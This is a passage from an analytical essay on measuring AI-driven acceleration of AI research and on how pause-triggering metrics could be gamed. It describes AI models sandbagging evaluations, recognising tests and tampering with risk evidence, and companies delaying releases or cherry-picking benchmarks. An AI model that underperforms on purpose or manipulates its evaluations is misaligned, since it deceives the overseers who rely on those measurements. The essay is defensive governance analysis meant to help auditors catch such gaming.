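| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | Mythos Preview: 158.9 | Old trend, shifted up |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | Mythos 5: 161.3 | No further change of slope, but "not conclusive" |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 | Mythos 5: 159.5; Opus 5: 160.7 | One-time jump |

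Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because Anthropic refits the index each time. Mythos 5's score fell by almost two points between June and September, although the model hadn't changed. In the September fit, the newer of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points ahead, but comparing only their headline scores would suggest that progress had stopped. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that all the values on the plot had shifted slightly.

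Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic took this as evidence against a feedback loop, in which each model's gains would have fed into the next and widened the distance. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, though the tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

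Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size because it matched the larger Mythos 5, whereas Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had stayed on the old trend line. Opus 5's score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, but its lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be meaningful, so Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation as a non-frontier model. By September, however, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier model.

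With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump was "a one-time event" that had moved the whole trend line up. The scores support this fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by 4.9 points in the five months after Mythos Preview, if we add the gains measured within the June and September fits. The old pace would have produced a rise of 5.5 points, and double that pace would have produced 11. But the upper end of Mythos 5.1's 95% interval is seven points above its estimate, so a doubling is unlikely but still possible.

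In the same system card, Anthropic said it believed that using recent models internally had been a key factor in *maintaining* its rate of progress. If research would otherwise have slowed, AI could be doing a growing share of the work even if the trend stayed steady. Anthropic had excluded this case from its threshold in July, so it didn't count as a crossing. The company found no sustained doubling due to AI, but it reported early signs of possible acceleration and warned that its indicators lag. METR saw an above-trend result on one task, a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks.

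The higher level therefore lasted, but the faster pace didn't, at least until September. Then in November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. On Epoch's public index, the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was about twice the normal gain. That puts Fable 5.2 nearly five months ahead of the normal pace, which another one-off jump about the size of April's could explain. But a company that gains an extra five months of progress every seven months is progressing at 1.7 times its old pace, whatever causes each jump.

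## How a metric changes once a pause depends on it

Anthropic lost little by announcing in November that it had met its threshold, because the threshold mostly commits the company to extra work. A rule that stopped development would change what companies want from a metric. They now want high scores. Meta, for example, tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. Under a pause rule, a company would want a low slope ratio. It could get one by lowering or delaying its newest scores, or by retesting its older models with better tools so that the newest model seems to add less.

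### Holding models back

Suppose a company gains 17.5 points on Epoch's index in three months. That is five times the baseline pace of 14 points a year, which is enough to trigger the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose. If the company keeps the new model to itself for another three months, the same gain covers six months and the ratio falls to 2.5. A delay of four and a half months would lower it to 2. Meanwhile, the company's researchers can use the model to build its successor, which is what the rule is meant to detect. Release schedules also change for unrelated reasons, which can raise or lower the measured rate, but a company trying to avoid a pause would change them to lower it.

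The company could also release weaker versions first. If it made the improvement in three equal steps, three months apart, measured progress would never exceed 1.7 times the baseline. OpenAI's threshold is simpler to get around, because OpenAI decides which release counts as a new generation.

Any metric that dates models by public release has this weakness, including capability indices, time horizons and Arena ratings. Anterola and colleagues foresee such delays and suggest that outside audits may be needed to observe capabilities in time. An auditor could check when staff first used a model and could test copies saved during training.

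Even without any cheating, including unreleased models can change the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with normal progress before and after. He thinks adding the internal models makes that reading untenable, and doing so raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

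### Choosing the tests and the budget

Combined indices are the most exposed to a biased choice of benchmarks. The imaginary model that scored 65% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI would seem about four months of normal progress further ahead if judged on WeirdML alone than on ARC-AGI alone. Epoch limits this effect by requiring at least four scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the rate of progress hardly depended on which benchmarks it included, which Anterola and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But the paper picked benchmarks at random, and a company trying to avoid a pause wouldn't choose them that way.

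Even analysts acting in good faith can get very different results depending on their method. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and one explanation that METR considered is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the trigger were a ratio of 2, a company that could choose its analysis after seeing the results could therefore choose whether to set it off. The remedy is to fix the benchmarks and the method in advance, then recalculate the ratio with each benchmark left out in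 turn to see whether any one of them decides the outcome.

METR runs its own time-horizon tests, so companies can't choose the tasks, but they can choose what to train on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's original tasks were public, and that most of those lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. A company could raise its model's horizon by buying similar training tasks, or keep it down by avoiding them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the two- to four-hour ones, of which there were only six. The post suggests that this may have been because most of the six were security contests and Anthropic was being careful about cybersecurity. This explanation is a guess, but an auditor who broke the results down by subject would notice such a gap.

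Limits on computation are harder to spot because every test needs some limit. Newer models often make better use of extra computation, so the same limit can lower their scores more. Suppose it lowers last year's model by one point on the index and this year's by six. A true gain of 28 points then measures as 23, and a doubling measures as a ratio of 1.6. Anterola and colleagues call such a limit conservative because a rule that triggers despite it is more convincing. That is correct, but when the rule doesn't trigger, the limit may be the reason. Evaluators can check by testing each model at several computation budgets and seeing whether its score is still rising at the largest one.

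A company could also understate its effective compute by spending months tuning the old training method that serves as the reference and hardly any time on the new one, which would shrink the measured gain in efficiency. An auditor would have to check that the company put similar effort into tuning both methods.

### Models that do worse than they could

A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests used for the metric, a practice called sandbagging. The model could hold back even without such training if it recognises that it is being tested.

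Anterola and colleagues report that recent system cards describe frontier models as increasingly aware of being evaluated. They warn that a model may underperform in a trial it recognises. This could explain an unexpected dip in one series of results, although the samples were small enough for the dip to be noise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It adds that by the time AI can automate research, AI may also be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, so evaluators should consider whether it has tampered with the evidence. That evidence includes the growth rate if AI systems run the tests and fit the trend line.

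If models underperformed on tests by a constant amount, the measured rate of progress would be unaffected, but growing underperformance would hide an acceleration, and models seem to be increasingly aware of when they are being tested. Every metric that relies on test scores is vulnerable to this, even if the questions are secret, because a model might recognise a test by its style. Records of real work are harder to fake, since a company that made its model useless for research would already have more or less paused. An auditor should be suspicious if a model fails research tests while the company's engineers rely on it heavily.

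### Private benchmarks and outside testers

In early August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a system that relies on the government measuring AI capabilities that companies have a motive to hide. In its main example, the US government would require each company to spend at least 70% of its computation on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, publishing the results and most of the code from that research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The government would adjust the minimums based on its measurements of frontier capabilities. It could use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on risky abilities such as automating AI research.

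Ideally, the index would include some private benchmarks, and outside organisations would test the companies' internal models. Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train a model to pass or fail them, and access to internal models removes the benefit of delaying a release. Adjusting the minimums in small steps should also weaken the motive to cheat, because scoring just below a line would no longer determine whether development continues at full speed or stops.

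The AI Futures Project expects some gaming anyway. For example, a company might make its AI deliberately underperform on tests of AI research to avoid tighter limits. The project suggests fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, presumably because a model should need less training to recover a hidden ability than to learn a new one. It also suggests having AI auditors review all of the company's AI research for signs that someone trained the model to underperform.

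According to the project, these checks would probably work, but it reports no experiments and describes the proposals as tentative ideas from about a week of work. Fine-tuning would need a comparison with older models given the same training, because some of the improvement would be real learning. An AI auditor may be unreliable for the same reasons as the model it audits, especially if the same company built both.

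Private benchmarks have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check a secret answer key for errors, and the physics benchmarks had many even though people could inspect them. The questions also reach the company's computers the first time someone tests one of its models, so evaluators would have to keep writing new ones.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests what access to a company can achieve. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report hadn't established this.

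The autumn assessment went much further. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models. They could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, for example, Anthropic publicly estimated a speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. Readers of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

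METR still couldn't publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that the information could speed up other developers. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November decision. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an October review of another part of the August report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It didn't, and it made no redactions. But a pause rule would be weak if the company under review could block the finding that triggers it.

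Anthropic's policy promises better terms in some cases. Reviewers would see the whole risk report except for legally necessary redactions, would have no financial interest in the company, and could criticise it in public as long as they kept its secrets. The policy guarantees this review only if Anthropic itself has concluded that a model crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model hadn't crossed the threshold, the policy wouldn't require the review that might correct the mistake. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily.

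### Any alarm, every alarm, or a second opinion

Using several metrics makes gaming harder only if the rule combines them sensibly. Suppose each of three metrics has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year of normal progress and a 20% chance of missing a real doubling. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires all three to agree has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in such a year (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but it detects a real doubling only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

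The last two columns are instead for the case where about half of each metric's errors come from a flaw all three share, such as a faulty benchmark.

| Rule | False alarms, independent (%) | Misses, independent (%) | False alarms, shared flaw (%) | Misses, shared flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one fires | 27.1 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 10.1 |
| Two of three fire | 2.8 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 13.1 |
| All three fire | 0.1 | 48.8 | 5.0 | 36.8 |

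When all three metrics share a flaw, requiring them to agree lets through about 50 times as many false alarms as it would if their errors were independent. If the chance that progress has doubled starts at 10%, one alarm raises it to 47%. Three independent alarms raise it to 98%, but three alarms with the shared flaw raise it to only 58%, so the second and third add little evidence.

Epoch's general index and its maths index overlap in this way because they use some of the same tests. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced the trend in time horizons from overall accuracy alone, so agreement between a time horizon and a percentage score on the same tasks confirms almost nothing. A second metric is more useful if it comes from different tasks, different testers or a different kind of record, such as how the company uses its chips.

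The all-must-fire rule looks even worse with gaming, because it never fires if a company can hold down just one of the three metrics. With independent errors, the two-of-three rule would then miss 36% of real doublings, and the any-one rule would miss 4%.

An evaluator could instead use a sensitive metric to raise an alert and a slower, more careful investigation to confirm it. If the alert goes off falsely in 30% of normal years and misses 5% of doublings, and the investigation wrongly confirms 5% of false alerts and rejects 10% of real ones, the combination gives false alarms in 1.5% of normal years and misses 14.5% of doublings. However, it also leads to a needless investigation in 30% of normal years and some delay in confirming real doublings. Investigators also have to use evidence that the alert didn't, such as new private tests, or they will repeat its mistakes.

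Anthropic's speed condition requires both a doubling and a plausible link to automation, and each added requirement is another chance to miss a real case. The policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which could work as alerts.

### Whether the cause should matter

The case for considering what caused a speedup is that the cause affects whether the speedup will continue. A faster pace that comes from buying chips lasts only as long as the spending keeps growing, while one that comes from AI may increase further as models improve. A rule that doesn't account for the cause could pause a company over an ordinary investment or one unusually large model like Claude Mythos Preview.

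Anterola and colleagues think fast progress is enough to trigger a pause when its cause is uncertain, because other dangers arrive sooner whatever the cause. Network defenders have less time to prepare for an attacker's model that arrives early, whether it came from AI-driven research or a bigger data centre. In September, Amodei argued for slowing down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His main worry was AI-driven progress, but his argument about time applies to any cause.

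It is also hard to prove that AI caused an acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A rule based on speed alone could therefore have triggered a pause months before one that required AI to be the main cause. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't check them.

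The wording of an attribution clause can decide whether a pause is triggered. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.72 times the baseline. At that same 80% share, a rule that required AI alone to double the pace wouldn't trigger a pause until overall progress reached 2.25 times the baseline. Anthropic's rule is less strict. It requires only that the overall pace double and that AI has plausibly contributed substantially to the doubling.

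I think the case for triggering a pause on speed alone is stronger for a short pause than for a long one. The company holds nearly all the evidence about the cause of the speed, so if a pause required proof, the company would benefit from keeping that evidence private. Under Davidson's proposal, uncertainty about the cause leads to a pause, so the quickest way for a company to resume work would be to open its records to an auditor.
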